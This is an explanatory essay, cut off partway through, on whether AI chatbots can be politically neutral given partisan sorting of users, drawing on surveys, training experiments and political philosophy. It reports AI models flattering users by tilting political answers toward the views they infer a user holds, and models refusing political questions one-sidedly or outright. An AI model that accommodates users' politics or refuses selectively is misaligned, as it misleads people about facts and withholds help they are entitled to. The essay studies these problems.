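# Can an AI Model Be Politically Neutral When Its Audience Is Politically Sorted?

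## What is a politically sorted audience, and why does it matter to an AI model?

A politically neutral AI model aims to answer political questions without favouring one side. Neutrality is an issue for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok because people of every party ask them questions, and those people disagree about both politics and what an impartial answer looks like.

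Suppose two Americans ask the same model whether voters should have to show photo identification at the polls. The first regards an identity check as an ordinary safeguard, and expects an impartial answer to present it that way before turning to the objections. The second believes the check addresses a problem that hardly exists and turns away eligible voters, and expects an impartial answer to begin with those problems. The model gives both the same three paragraphs: an argument from election security, an argument from access to the vote, and a refusal to take a side. The first user thinks the middle paragraph reads like a campaign leaflet. The second thinks giving the two arguments equal space favours the other side.

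They both received the model's *default answer*, which it gives when the user has provided no instruction about viewpoint and no information about themselves. *Slant* is how far an answer favours one side, as judged by a stated rater or measured on a stated scale. Raters from different communities judge slant from different starting points, and a community's *zero point* is the position its members perceive as unslanted.

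Suppose answers to the voter ID question fall on a line from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly in favour), and the first user's community sees +0.3 as neutral while the second's sees −0.3 as neutral. A default answer at 0 is then 0.3 too far left for the first community and 0.3 too far right for the second. Moving the answer to +0.3 satisfies the first community but makes it 0.6 too far right for the second. No position on the line satisfies both, but real answers also differ in other ways, such as which facts come first and which words describe them, so some rewrites may please both communities.

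### Partisan sorting and audience sorting

*Partisan sorting* is the process by which people's party, ideology and positions on separate issues come to line up. *The Partisan Sort* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Levendusky, describes how this happened in the United States. Party leaders moved apart, which made it clearer to voters what each party stood for, and voters then brought their party and ideology into line. Conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans, once common, became rare. Sorting can happen without anyone's opinions becoming more extreme. For example, the share of the country that favours stricter gun laws might stay at half, while those supporters go from being spread across both parties to being mostly in one. Lilliana Mason's *Uncivil Agreement* (2018) extends the idea to race and religion, which have also come to line up with party, and argues that this makes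 people more hostile to the other party even where their policy views remain moderate. Sorting is far from complete, since many people still hold positions that do not match their ideology.

Partisan sorting changes who is unhappy with a model's default answers. In an unsorted public, someone who finds the answer on voter ID slanted may well be content with the answer on abortion or trade, so complaints come from different people on different issues. In a sorted public, the same two groups disagree about what counts as neutral on issue after issue. A model whose defaults lean slightly one way across the board will annoy the same people every time, and they can reasonably conclude that the model is biased against them.

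*Audience sorting* is the tendency of politically different people to choose different AI models. A country could be thoroughly sorted by party and still put all its questions to one chatbot, whose default answers would then be judged against both zero points. If each party had its own chatbot, each developer would have only one zero point to consider and could satisfy its users quite easily, but the two sides would hear different things. Some chatbots are already built to appeal to one side. Brookings, in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, used the Political Compass Test, a quiz that places the test-taker on two political dimensions, to examine new chatbots built to be more conservative than the mainstream ones. Audience sorting also determines whose reactions a developer collects, so models with different audiences may drift further apart over time.

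### Where a model's political tendencies come from

A language model can have political tendencies even if nobody deliberately gives it political opinions. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text from websites, books, news and forums. This stage, called pretraining, makes common patterns in the text more likely to appear in the model's output, including the words people usually use to discuss immigration and the arguments that usually follow a mention of gun control. The text is not a representative sample of the public, because people who write a lot and institutions that publish a lot supply more of it than others do.

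Developers then adjust the model with human preference feedback. Usually, a person compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one and less likely to produce answers like the other. A rater's political preferences can influence that choice even if no one asks about them.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect with simulated raters. The researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly, and had a model generate eight candidate answers to each. Each simulated rater preferred the candidate with the most support in their party. One copy of the model learned from a pool of raters that was 90% Democratic, and a second copy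 from a pool that was 90% Republican. The researchers then tested both copies on 160 questions not used in training. The two copies chose different answers on 12% of the questions for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of that divergence could be noise, because the researchers did not train two copies on identical feedback for comparison. The direction of the divergence is harder to explain as noise, because in all five runs for each of the three models, the copy with mostly Democratic raters gave, on average, the answers that Democrats favour more.

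These are small models, and the 90/10 split is a deliberate stress test. With a gentler training schedule, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3 to 4% of the questions. The experiment shows that raters' politics can get into a model this way, but it gives little idea of how much gets into a commercial one.

The last influence is the system prompt, instructions that the developer, or another company building on the model, places before the user's first message. Either might use it to have the model present several views on contested topics or keep its own opinion out of the reply. Because a system prompt takes effect at once and doesn't alter the trained model, it is the easiest way to change a default answer and the easiest to change without users noticing.

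### Why feedback rewards agreement

Preference feedback can also lead a model to shift its answers, left or right, toward the views it attributes to the user. This is *accommodation*, which researchers often call sycophancy. An accommodating model might praise voter ID laws to a user who has mentioned voting Republican and criticise them to one who has mentioned volunteering for a Democrat. *Identity cues* are details like these that reveal the user's politics in a prompt or conversation.

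People tend to like answers that agree with them. If raters on both sides reward agreement, any fixed answer on voter ID will displease about half of them, while a model that infers each rater's views and matches them can please nearly everyone. Training that maximises approval will favour matching wherever the prompts contain enough cues about the rater's views.

In a smaller experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on an even mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each example labelled by the user's party. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on roughly 19 to 24% of unseen questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on only 3 to 4%, although it had shifted more than Mistral when the whole audience leaned one way. Each model was trained only once, so this difference may not hold up, but it suggests that political feedback can change a model's answers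 either for everyone or separately for each user.

OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in the spring of 2025 after users found it absurdly flattering. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, reports that the company then promised to rely less on short-term feedback and on guesses about what users intend. The essay says such guesses are risky in politics because a person asking a political question may be ambivalent, angry, or just testing the model, and a model that tries to infer the answer the person wants from tone and history will tend toward agreement. The essay also cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their political views, even though those chatbots left them less informed.

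*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), explains why even a sophisticated user can only partly correct for this. The paper models an AI that has better information than the user about some fact relevant to the user's decision, and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. Such an AI tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. A sophisticated user expects the tilt and subtracts it. But the AI also makes its advice less responsive to the facts, so good news and bad news sound more alike, and the user can't recover the information that is lost. A user who underestimates the tilt does worse still, because he mistakes the accommodation for evidence and revises his factual beliefs to suit his politics.

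### Do partisans choose different models?

Heseltine, Bail, Törnberg, Schimmel and Barrie (2026) tested audience sorting experimentally in *Political Identity Drives Choice of Large Language Models*. According to Törnberg and colleagues, 1,884 participants in the United States evaluated outputs from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that paid them for accurate answers. The researchers randomised whether participants saw real brand names or neutral labels, and whether they saw political material or general knowledge first.

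Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. If there were only two models, one suited to each party, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60% of each party chose the model suited to it and 40% chose the other. That is a noticeable lean, but far from a split into two separate audiences.

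The gap between the parties doubled in the task that paid participants for accuracy. If people picked a politically congenial model merely because they enjoyed its answers, the payment should have drawn both parties toward whichever model seemed most reliable and narrowed the gap. One explanation is that partisans sincerely think the congenial model is more accurate. That would make the sorting harder to undo, since people who think they already use the best source have no reason to look elsewhere. The result doesn't show that the payment doubled the gap, however, because the paid task came later, after participants had had time to form impressions of the four systems, and that alone could have widened it.

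Participants were also loyal, with some 71% returning to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected from random picks among four equally attractive options. Brand names increased this loyalty. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates from the experiment imply that repeat choice was about 65% when the models were unnamed and about 77% when they were named. Such loyalty can come from inertia, but also from a stable and reasonable judgement that one model is better.

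The experiment limits what we can conclude about politics as the cause of the gap, because the researchers could randomise labels and topics but not party membership. Democrats and Republicans also differ in education, age and much else that might affect which chatbot they like. Nor does the size of the gap show how strongly people respond to slant. On the left–right scale that Törnberg and colleagues use, which runs from −1 to 1, the 19.9-point gap would fit users who are moderately sensitive to politics and see the models as fairly far apart. It would fit equally well if users were twice as sensitive and saw the models as half as far apart, in which case a developer could lose half the public over a slant that most auditors would consider trivial.

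### Most users still share a few models

Audience sorting has not gone very far outside the laboratory. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. In that survey, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots, counting independents who lean toward each party. ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 44% of all adults, followed by Gemini at 24%, Copilot at 17% and Meta AI at 14%. Grok and Claude, the two systems on which partisans diverged in the experiment, were used by 8% and 6%.

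Pew did not publish the brand figures by party, but its totals make it unlikely that chatbots have separate Republican and Democratic audiences. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT, then only about 5% use chatbots but not ChatGPT. Republicans who use chatbots make up roughly 22% of all adults. Even if that entire 5% were Republican, more than three-quarters of Republican chatbot users would still use ChatGPT. The same calculation for Democrats gives about 80%. Sampling error could shift these minimums by several points, but most chatbot users in each party would still use ChatGPT.

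The market-research firm EMI Research Solutions provides the one direct breakdown of brands by party. Its report, *From "I've Heard of That" to "I Use It"*, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that platforms ranked in the same order across political groups. These figures are well above Pew's, which suggests a sample of unusually keen internet users, so the shared ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

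People also use more than one model. In a March survey by Ipsos (2026) and the research group Epoch AI, 31% of 2,021 US adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, 21% Gemini, 11% Copilot, 8% Meta AI, 5% Grok and 3% Claude. About half had used no AI service. The shares imply an average of roughly 1.7 services per user, so someone who uses Grok may also use ChatGPT. Ipsos weighted the sample by party identification and 2024 vote, so the totals should reflect the country's partisan balance reasonably well.

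Much of this use does not involve choosing a model. Of the people who had used Gemini, 47% had seen an AI summary at the top of ordinary Google results, compared with 39% who had gone to Gemini's own site or app. Most Copilot users encountered it inside another Microsoft product, and most Meta AI users inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. People's politics have little chance to affect which model they use when it comes with their search engine or office software. The market is changing, though, and YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) reported in August that only a third of recent users of generative AI most preferred ChatGPT, with Gemini at 18% and Claude at 6%. These preferences give some idea of where people might go if they did start to choose, although a preference is weaker than a habit.

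Work is the one area where a party gap in AI use does appear, but such a gap isn't necessarily due to party itself. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in a large Gallup panel of US workers used AI frequently in their jobs in the first quarter of 2026, meaning daily or a few times a week. An earlier version of the analysis, covering 2024 and 2025, found a raw gap of 4.8 points. About 57% of the Democrats in the sample had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans. Adjusting for education and basic demographics reduced the gap to a statistically insignificant 0.8 points. After further adjustment for occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than comparable Republicans to be frequent users.

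The panel did not ask which model people used, but the same thing could easily happen with individual models. A model's audience can become politically sorted even if nobody chooses the model for political reasons. For example, if Claude turned out to have mostly Democratic users, the reason might be that it is popular in occupations where Democrats are common. Its developer would still be getting feedback mostly from Democrats.

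### Who asks political questions

All these surveys count chatbot users, which is a weakness here because most chatbot use has nothing to do with politics. Only 13% of US adults get news from chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. In a survey of 2,499 adults by the UK's AI Security Institute, 13% of eligible British voters, or 32% of the country's chatbot users, had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election.

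Before the 2026 midterm elections, American voters in both parties were still wary of using AI to learn about the candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, an analysis in the newsletter Caucus AI, reported that 60% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 68% of independents considered themselves very unlikely to do so. Age made more difference than party to whether voters expected to seek information from chatbots, with 21% of those under 35 expecting to, against 8% of those over 65. Conversation records are better evidence of what people ask. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which draws on usage data from Claude's developer Anthropic, found that users mostly wanted information rather than recommendations, and that they asked for more of it near elections. But the records cover only one model, which a small share of the public uses.

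Nobody has yet published figures that combine the user's party, the model and the political content of the question. Without them, a good deal of sorting could go unnoticed. A Republican who drafts emails with ChatGPT but takes every question about immigration to Grok would count in the Pew survey as another user of ChatGPT, the country's most popular chatbot.

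## Is neutrality coherent when communities want opposite defaults?

Most chatbot users in both American parties still use ChatGPT, so its default answer on voter ID has to serve people with opposite ideas of what a neutral answer is. Whether its developer can aim at neutrality at all depends on what the word means, which political philosophers have debated for half a century in relation to the state. Many liberals hold that a government should not take sides between its citizens' *conceptions of the good*, meaning their ideas of what makes a life worth living. Critics reply that every government takes sides. A chatbot developer can't police or tax people, so the moral case for state neutrality doesn't automatically apply to it, but the philosophers' distinctions are still useful.

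### What "neutral" could mean

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and claimed only neutrality of aim for his own theory. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on conflicting ideals in responsible AI, interprets him as saying that no arrangement can satisfy all three. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), Kymlicka separates neutral justifications from neutral consequences, and takes Rawls to require only neutral justifications. The voter ID question illustrates how these ideas differ.

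According to Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), a state violates *neutral justification* when its fundamental reason for a policy is a judgement about the value of some conception of the good. A developer would violate it by making a model favour voter ID because the developer thinks election security matters more than ease of voting. This test is too permissive. Patten imagines legislators who have no opinion on whether the majority church's teachings are true, but who establish that church because they expect it to make the government look more legitimate. Their reason is neutral, yet they have given one religion an official privilege. Similarly, a developer could make its model argue for voter ID purely because most of its customers like the policy. The model would still be taking a side, even though the developer's reason involves no view about elections.

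*Neutral procedure* means applying the same rule to everyone. Patten defends a version he calls neutrality of treatment, using the example of a town that opens a public field to any group wanting to play a team sport. Nearly everyone wants softball, and the few who want cricket never find enough people for a match, but the town has treated the two sports alike because it gave both the same permission. A similar rule for voter ID would give each side one paragraph, containing the arguments its own supporters would choose. The rule would still be the same for both sides if readers found one paragraph more convincing.

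Many different rules apply equally to everyone, and the choice among them can favor one side. "Begin with the law as it stands" applies to both sides, but in a state that already requires ID it puts the supporters' position first. Carens discusses a similar choice in *Justice as evenhandedness*. A shared day off on Sunday suits Christians, so a hands-off state might move it to Wednesday, which has no religious significance. Carens objects that this makes Christians worse off and nobody better off. He would keep Sunday and give other believers comparable concessions, such as guaranteed time off on their own days of worship, an approach he calls evenhandedness. In tests of AI models, "even-handedness" has the narrower meaning of treating matching requests from opposing sides with the same helpfulness and quality. Both day-off policies follow a consistent principle, and people who disagree about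 Sunday will probably disagree about which principle is fair.

*Neutral effect* means helping or hindering each side equally. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz counted someone as fully neutral only if their actions have this effect and they act as they do for that reason. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) sets out Raz's argument, including an example he took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children ask their father to back them in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Raz concluded that the father can be both neutral and unfair.

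An answer about voter ID would have a neutral effect if, for instance, it moved as many readers toward supporting ID checks as toward opposing them. Hardly anything is neutral in this sense. Patten, following Kymlicka, points out that even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive, since people are free to leave them. A neutral effect may also not be desirable for an AI model. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to do so. If one side has better arguments, an informative answer will help that side.

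Stray and colleagues propose *equal acceptance* instead. They take the idea from mediation, where a mediator stays neutral to keep both parties' trust. They aim for maximum equal approval, meaning that opposing groups approve of an answer equally and no other answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. Researchers can measure approval by asking people, which is easier than finding out a developer's motives. But approval depends on the audience as well as the answer, so an answer could stop being neutral just because its readers changed.

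A single answer can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the model gives each side of the voter ID debate one paragraph, the developer chose that format because users find it clear, and an experiment shows that the answer moves readers slightly toward requiring ID. The justification and procedure are neutral, but the effect isn't. The developer could cancel the effect by weakening the paragraph in favour, but that would treat the two sides differently, and supporters of ID checks would probably approve of the answer less. Tahzib (2019), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, treats neutrality as having consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions. That description seems right, but a developer facing this conflict still has to decide which dimension to give up.

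### Opposite zero points in numbers

A developer who has settled on one meaning still has to deal with communities' different zero points. On the earlier line of voter ID answers from −1 to +1, one community's zero point might be −0.4 and the other's +0.4. A community with zero point *z* perceives a slant of *x* − *z* in an answer at *x*, so again no answer looks unslanted to both, and an answer at 0 looks slanted against each. Researchers have often found this pattern in reactions to the news. The *hostile media effect*, which Stray and colleagues cite, is the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against their side.

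The developer might choose a compromise, but several are possible. Suppose 70% of the public belong to the community at −0.4 and 30% to the community at +0.4.

| Compromise | Position | Slant perceived by the 70% | Slant perceived by the 30% | What it keeps as small as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | The largest slant that either community perceives |
| Weighted mean | −0.16 | +0.24 | −0.56 | The average squared slant per person |
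| Median | −0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | The average size of the slant per person |

There is a reasonable argument for each of the midpoint, the median and the weighted mean. The midpoint treats the communities as equals, regardless of size. The median is the position of the typical member of the public, and the average person perceives a slant of 0.24 there, compared with 0.4 at the midpoint, but it makes no concession to the minority. The weighted mean counts large slants more heavily than small ones, so it moves some way toward the minority. Choosing between them means deciding how much a minority's dissatisfaction should count against a majority's, which is the kind of political question that people hope a neutral model will avoid.

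The midpoint, which minimises the largest perceived slant, depends heavily on which groups count as communities, although it looks the most impartial because it ignores their sizes. Adding a group with 2% of the population and a zero point of +1 moves the midpoint from 0 to +0.3, while the median stays at −0.4 and the weighted mean barely moves.

Iwasa gives a related example in which two people want −4 and 6 units of some good from the state. Supplying 1 unit is neutral between them because it is 5 units from what each wants. If a third person wants exactly 1 unit, supplying that amount favours them, and no amount is equally far from what all three want.

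Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying an absurd amount, such as 1,000, which is far from what anyone wants. The distances would then be 1,004, 999 and 994, which are nearly equal in proportion, but the absolute gap between the best- and worst-treated person would grow from 5 to 10. Still, the example shows why equal dissatisfaction can't be the whole aim. A terrible answer can annoy everyone equally, so Stray and colleagues ask for approval that is both equal and as high as possible.

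### Answers that state both cases

All this arithmetic assumes that an answer is a single point on a line. Laws are often like that, since a state either requires photo ID or doesn't. But an explanation can contain both the case for a law and the case against it, so it should get two scores. Supporters would judge how well it states the case for ID checks, and opponents would judge how well it states the case against them. On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer that scores 0.2 on both might fall at the same point on the line as one that scores 0.9 on both, even though the second answer might satisfy nearly everyone. Improving one case needn't weaken the other, at least until the answer becomes too long to read.

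Stray and colleagues connect this approach to John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". Whether it satisfies a sorted audience depends on what people want from an answer. Someone who wants their own case stated fully and fairly can be content with the better answer, even if their zero point is +0.4. But someone who thinks the overall balance should favour ID checks, because the arguments for them are stronger, will still judge the answer by its position on the line. Stray and colleagues also found that some of their participants objected to seeing the opposing case at all.

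Opposite defaults therefore don't by themselves make neutrality incoherent. Neutrality becomes impossible when each community insists that the answer as a whole favor its side.

### Is full neutrality impossible?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that no AI model can be fully politically neutral, which they define as not favouring some viewpoints over others. They reason that valuing neutrality means endorsing tolerance and civility, which some people reject. Taking the middle of the political spectrum isn't neutral either, because moderate views are also positions, and inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. Nor could anyone confirm that a model was neutral, since consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions.

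Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. Models pick up biases from training text and human raters. They also produce their answers partly by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular person.

The point about tolerance rules out any claim to a neutrality that rests on no values. Iwasa relates a similar argument by the legal philosopher Michael Perry, that anyone who argues for neutral politics is arguing for one conception of politics against others, such as theocratic or Stalinist ones.

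Patten responds by treating neutrality as a *downstream* value, which people can adopt for reasons that aren't neutral. He imagines the United States staying out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. The motive is partial to Sweden, but the United States is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Likewise, a developer can treat supporters and opponents of voter ID alike because it believes in tolerance or wants to sell more subscriptions. This limits which views are owed neutrality, because in Patten's account people who want to deny others a fair chance to live by their own values can't consistently demand that chance for themselves. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that neutral justification may be possible for those who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

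Moderates are like Iwasa's third person. Someone who would require ID but have the state issue it free to everyone may like a middle-ground answer more than either side does. This matters if the developer has committed to being neutral toward moderates too. But an answer can present the moderates' case alongside the other two without taking a middle position.

The point about inaction is harder to answer. Raz used the example of Uruguay, which had no ties to either side in a war between Ethiopia and Somalia. Suppose only one of them lacked a militarily useful commodity that Uruguay could supply. If withholding it counts as hindering that country, Uruguay has to supply it to remain neutral. Yet most people would say that starting to supply one side in the middle of a war breaks neutrality. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline used to measure help and hindrance, and Raz saw no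 rational ground for preferring one baseline to another.

The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replies that when the countries went to war, they had rational expectations about who would supply them, and these expectations set the baseline. Iwasa answers that people can rationally expect different things in the same circumstances. A politically sorted audience has this problem because the baseline is an expectation about what an impartial answer contains, and the communities expect different things. Sadurski's solution works for a chatbot only if both communities can agree on a baseline while disagreeing about the issue.

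Agreement may be easier if the baseline covers less. Raz distinguished *comprehensive* neutrality, which covers everything relevant to a conflict, from *narrow* neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of the conflict. A country can be narrowly neutral if it keeps selling food to one army, but not if it sells that army weapons. Raz thought conflicts over the good life were comprehensive, because everything in life bears on them. Sadurski thought people could often confine such a conflict to one area, such as laws on obscene literature. Voter ID seems to be one such dispute. A model can write equally good talking points for both campaigns without having to make up for one campaign's larger budget.

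The remaining objections concern precision. An experiment can estimate how an answer changes opinions, and raters can compare how a model treats each side, though both methods have a margin of error. Developers can also test how much a model's answers to the same question vary and set a limit on the variation. These methods don't produce perfect neutrality, but they can show that one model is closer to a stated standard than another.

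The argument rules out neutrality toward every viewpoint on every question, but not neutrality between supporters and opponents of voter ID on that one question, judged by a test chosen in advance. This is much narrower than what most people have in mind when they ask for an unbiased chatbot, and someone still has to decide which groups the model should be neutral between.

Stray and colleagues suggest making that decision by counting people. If an answer has room for *k* positions, a like-minded group with at least 1/*k* of the population should be sure of representation. This guarantee is weak when *k* is small. With room for two positions, a group needs half the population to be sure of a place, so the 30% community in the example has no guarantee until there is room for four.

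### What the approximations achieve

Fisher and colleagues recommend approximating neutrality, and quote Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa reads the book that remark comes from as arguing that a state can't even approximate neutrality. The two readings can be reconciled, because a departure from neutrality can be measured as small or large only against an agreed baseline.

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques. Some apply to a single output, some to a whole system, and one to the ecosystem of models that people use.

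| Level | Technique | What it would mean for voter ID | A cost that Fisher and colleagues identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Output | Avoidance | The model describes existing ID laws without discussing whether they are a good idea | The user may be frustrated, or take a fact for an endorsement |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out every reasonable view | Answers grow long, and someone has to define "reasonable" |
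| Output | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels it | The biased content can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same treatment | The model can't adapt to individual needs |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets an answer that matches their politics | The model may reinforce users' biases |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | A bias can influence people who know about it |
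| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Users may get contradictory answers |

These techniques don't all lead toward the same ideal. Uniform and reflective neutrality are opposites, so a developer can't move a model closer to both. Suppose two communities have zero points at −0.4 and +0.4. A uniform model gives everyone the same answer, and if that answer is a point on the line, at least one community perceives a slant. Reflective neutrality, which is a more flattering name for accommodation, gives −0.4 to one community and +0.4 to the other, so neither perceives a slant.

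Fisher and colleagues' formal definition of neutrality through diversity requires the variance of the models' answers to exceed some threshold, which doesn't ensure that the answers are balanced. Two models at −0.4 and +0.4 have a variance of 0.16, but so do two models at +0.2 and +1, both of which favour ID checks. The definition would also need a condition on where the answers are centred. Even then, a diverse set of models would do little for someone who uses only one of them.

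Fisher and colleagues also tested which output techniques now-superseded models used. When asked for opinions on political topics, GPT-4o set out several views in 99% of cases. DeepSeek's R1 did so in 69%, and took a side without labelling it in another 21%. The researchers thought 48 questions about universal human rights called for a plain answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views in 69% of cases and GPT-4o in 35%. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o classified the responses and a human check of a small sample reached only 75% agreement. Still, the human rights results illustrate a difficulty with pluralism, which is that someone has to decide which questions are open enough to deserve several views, and that decision can itself be partisan.

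### Is refusing to answer neutral?

Refusal is appealing because a model that doesn't answer questions about voter ID can't slant its answers. Universities have considered similar policies for their own public statements. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) notes that "institutional neutrality" has no single definition and sometimes means silence.

A refusal can easily have a neutral justification, and it is neutral in procedure if the model refuses matching requests from both sides. But a model that writes a speech against voter ID and declines to write one in favour is helping one side. Fisher and colleagues warn that one-sided refusals can bias a system as a whole, even though each refusal may look harmless. *NewsBench* (2026), which grades AI answers about the news against editorial standards developed by experts, counts selective refusals and omissions as signs of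 political lean. It does not claim that its definition of neutrality is the only one or the best.

Refusal is harder to defend as neutral in its effects. A user who gets no answer keeps the opinion they had or looks elsewhere, which helps the side with the better-known arguments, much as the father's silence helps the older child. Fisher and colleagues point out that a refusal can also keep members of a minority from learning their rights. In *‘The case for neutrality as academic freedom’: a response*, Standring makes the general objection that neutrality in the face of injustice maintains the status quo, as part of his argument that an association of political scientists should take a stance on violence in Palestine.

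Silence protects the status quo in many cases, as the objection says, but not always. If a well-funded campaign is trying to repeal an ID law and voters have heard little in the law's defence, a refusal helps the campaign. A refusal favours whichever side is stronger outside the conversation, and the developer may not know which one that is.

Perhaps a neutral party should sometimes help the weaker side. *The 'Neutral' Mediator's Perennial Dilemma* (Bogdanoski, 2012) argues that mediators can remain neutral when they intervene in a power imbalance, because the meaning of neutrality depends on the parties and their circumstances. But a mediator usually deals with both parties and can observe how they treat each other, while a chatbot usually hears from one user and has little evidence about the balance of power.

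Stray and colleagues consider a related objection to their standard, that formal equality between unequal parties reproduces the status quo. They reply that equal approval already favours small groups, since a 30% minority counts for as much as a 70% majority. They add that openly favouring one side would tend to drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that people often dispute which side has more power. The reply about small groups does not hold when the less powerful side is the majority, as Black South Africans were under apartheid. The other two replies are more convincing for a chatbot that serves a whole country, but they are reasons for caution and do not show that equal treatment is always fair.

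Refusing to answer does worst when responses are judged by whether people accept them. Stray and colleagues cite refusal as a response that can have no slant and still fail to maximise approval. It is especially hard to defend when people on all sides need the information. Patten notes that a city can send its fire service to a synagogue without favouring Judaism, because it offers the same service to everyone and everyone values it. Information about polling places, registration deadlines and accepted documents is similar. Refusing to tell someone which documents to bring is also more serious than refusing to summarise the debate over voter ID, because they might be unable to vote without that information.

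### When there is room for only one word

A model has no room to state both cases if a user demands a yes or no, as some political quizzes do. When Brookings gave chatbots two political quizzes, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer the questions. Refusing doesn't solve the problem of vocabulary, though, because even a balanced answer has to use some name for the things it discusses. A model can avoid both "election integrity law" and "voter suppression law" by writing "photo ID law", which most people on either side would probably accept. Sometimes no such term is available. Many Irish nationalists call Northern Ireland's second city Derry and many unionists call it Londonderry, so a map label with room for only one name will favour one side.

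Governments face the same problem with languages. Carens describes Kymlicka's argument that every state has to choose which languages to use for official business, and that this choice is never culturally neutral.

In the numerical example, a forced choice leaves only the two ends of the line, −1 and +1. The community at −0.4 then perceives a slant of −0.6 or +1.4, and the community at +0.4 perceives −1.4 or +0.6. Choosing by coin toss would make the average answer 0, but each user would still get an answer that both communities consider slanted. The model could copy whichever word the user has already used. This is often polite, but it is also a small accommodation, and it doesn't help when the user hasn't used either word.

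Carens describes a modified ideal of neutrality that fits these cases well, in which unavoidable partiality is a regrettable necessity to be kept to a minimum. Where there is room, a model following this ideal would give both names for a city and explain who uses which. If a user told it to argue for one side, it could do so and label the result as one-sided, as Fisher and colleagues recommend for prompts that force a viewpoint. When the model presents both sides, it has to put one first, and it could alternate the order between conversations. Alternating works better here than choosing a city's name by coin toss, because a reader who sees the opposing case first still gets to read their own.

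## What do opinion surveys given to models measure?

Forced choices are awkward for a model that is meant to be neutral, but they make its answers easy to score. Much of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from *bias audits* that use them. A bias audit puts political questions or tasks to a model and scores the answers against a benchmark. Most often, researchers give the model a questionnaire written for people and see where its answers fall. Models from many developers have scored left of centre, but the scores depend a good deal on how the researchers ask the questions. Some people nonetheless take these scores as proof that the developers built in their own politics.

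### How a survey audit works

Researchers often take their questions from an existing opinion poll, because the pollsters have already tested the wording and recorded how thousands of people answered. They put each question to the model with its options labelled A, B, C and so on. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers with access to those probabilities can look up the ones for the option letters and rescale them to add up to 100%. Without that access, they can ask the question repeatedly and count the answers.

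*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) distinguishes two ways to score a model's answers. One uses a fixed key that gives points for each answer, as the Political Compass Test does. The other compares the model's answers with those of real people, which requires a measure of how far apart the two sets of answers are.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares sets of answers using the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least movement of answers between options needed to make one set match the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them by two options adds 0.2.

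Suppose a survey asks about requiring photo ID to vote, with four options running from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly favour). Democrats split 40/30/20/10 percent across the options and Republicans split 10/20/30/40. The model always picks option 2. To match the Democrats, 40% of its answers would have to move one step to option 1, 20% one step to option 3, and 10% two steps to option 4, a total distance of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. The distance to the Republicans is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.2, so an auditor would record the model as closer to the Democrats on this question.

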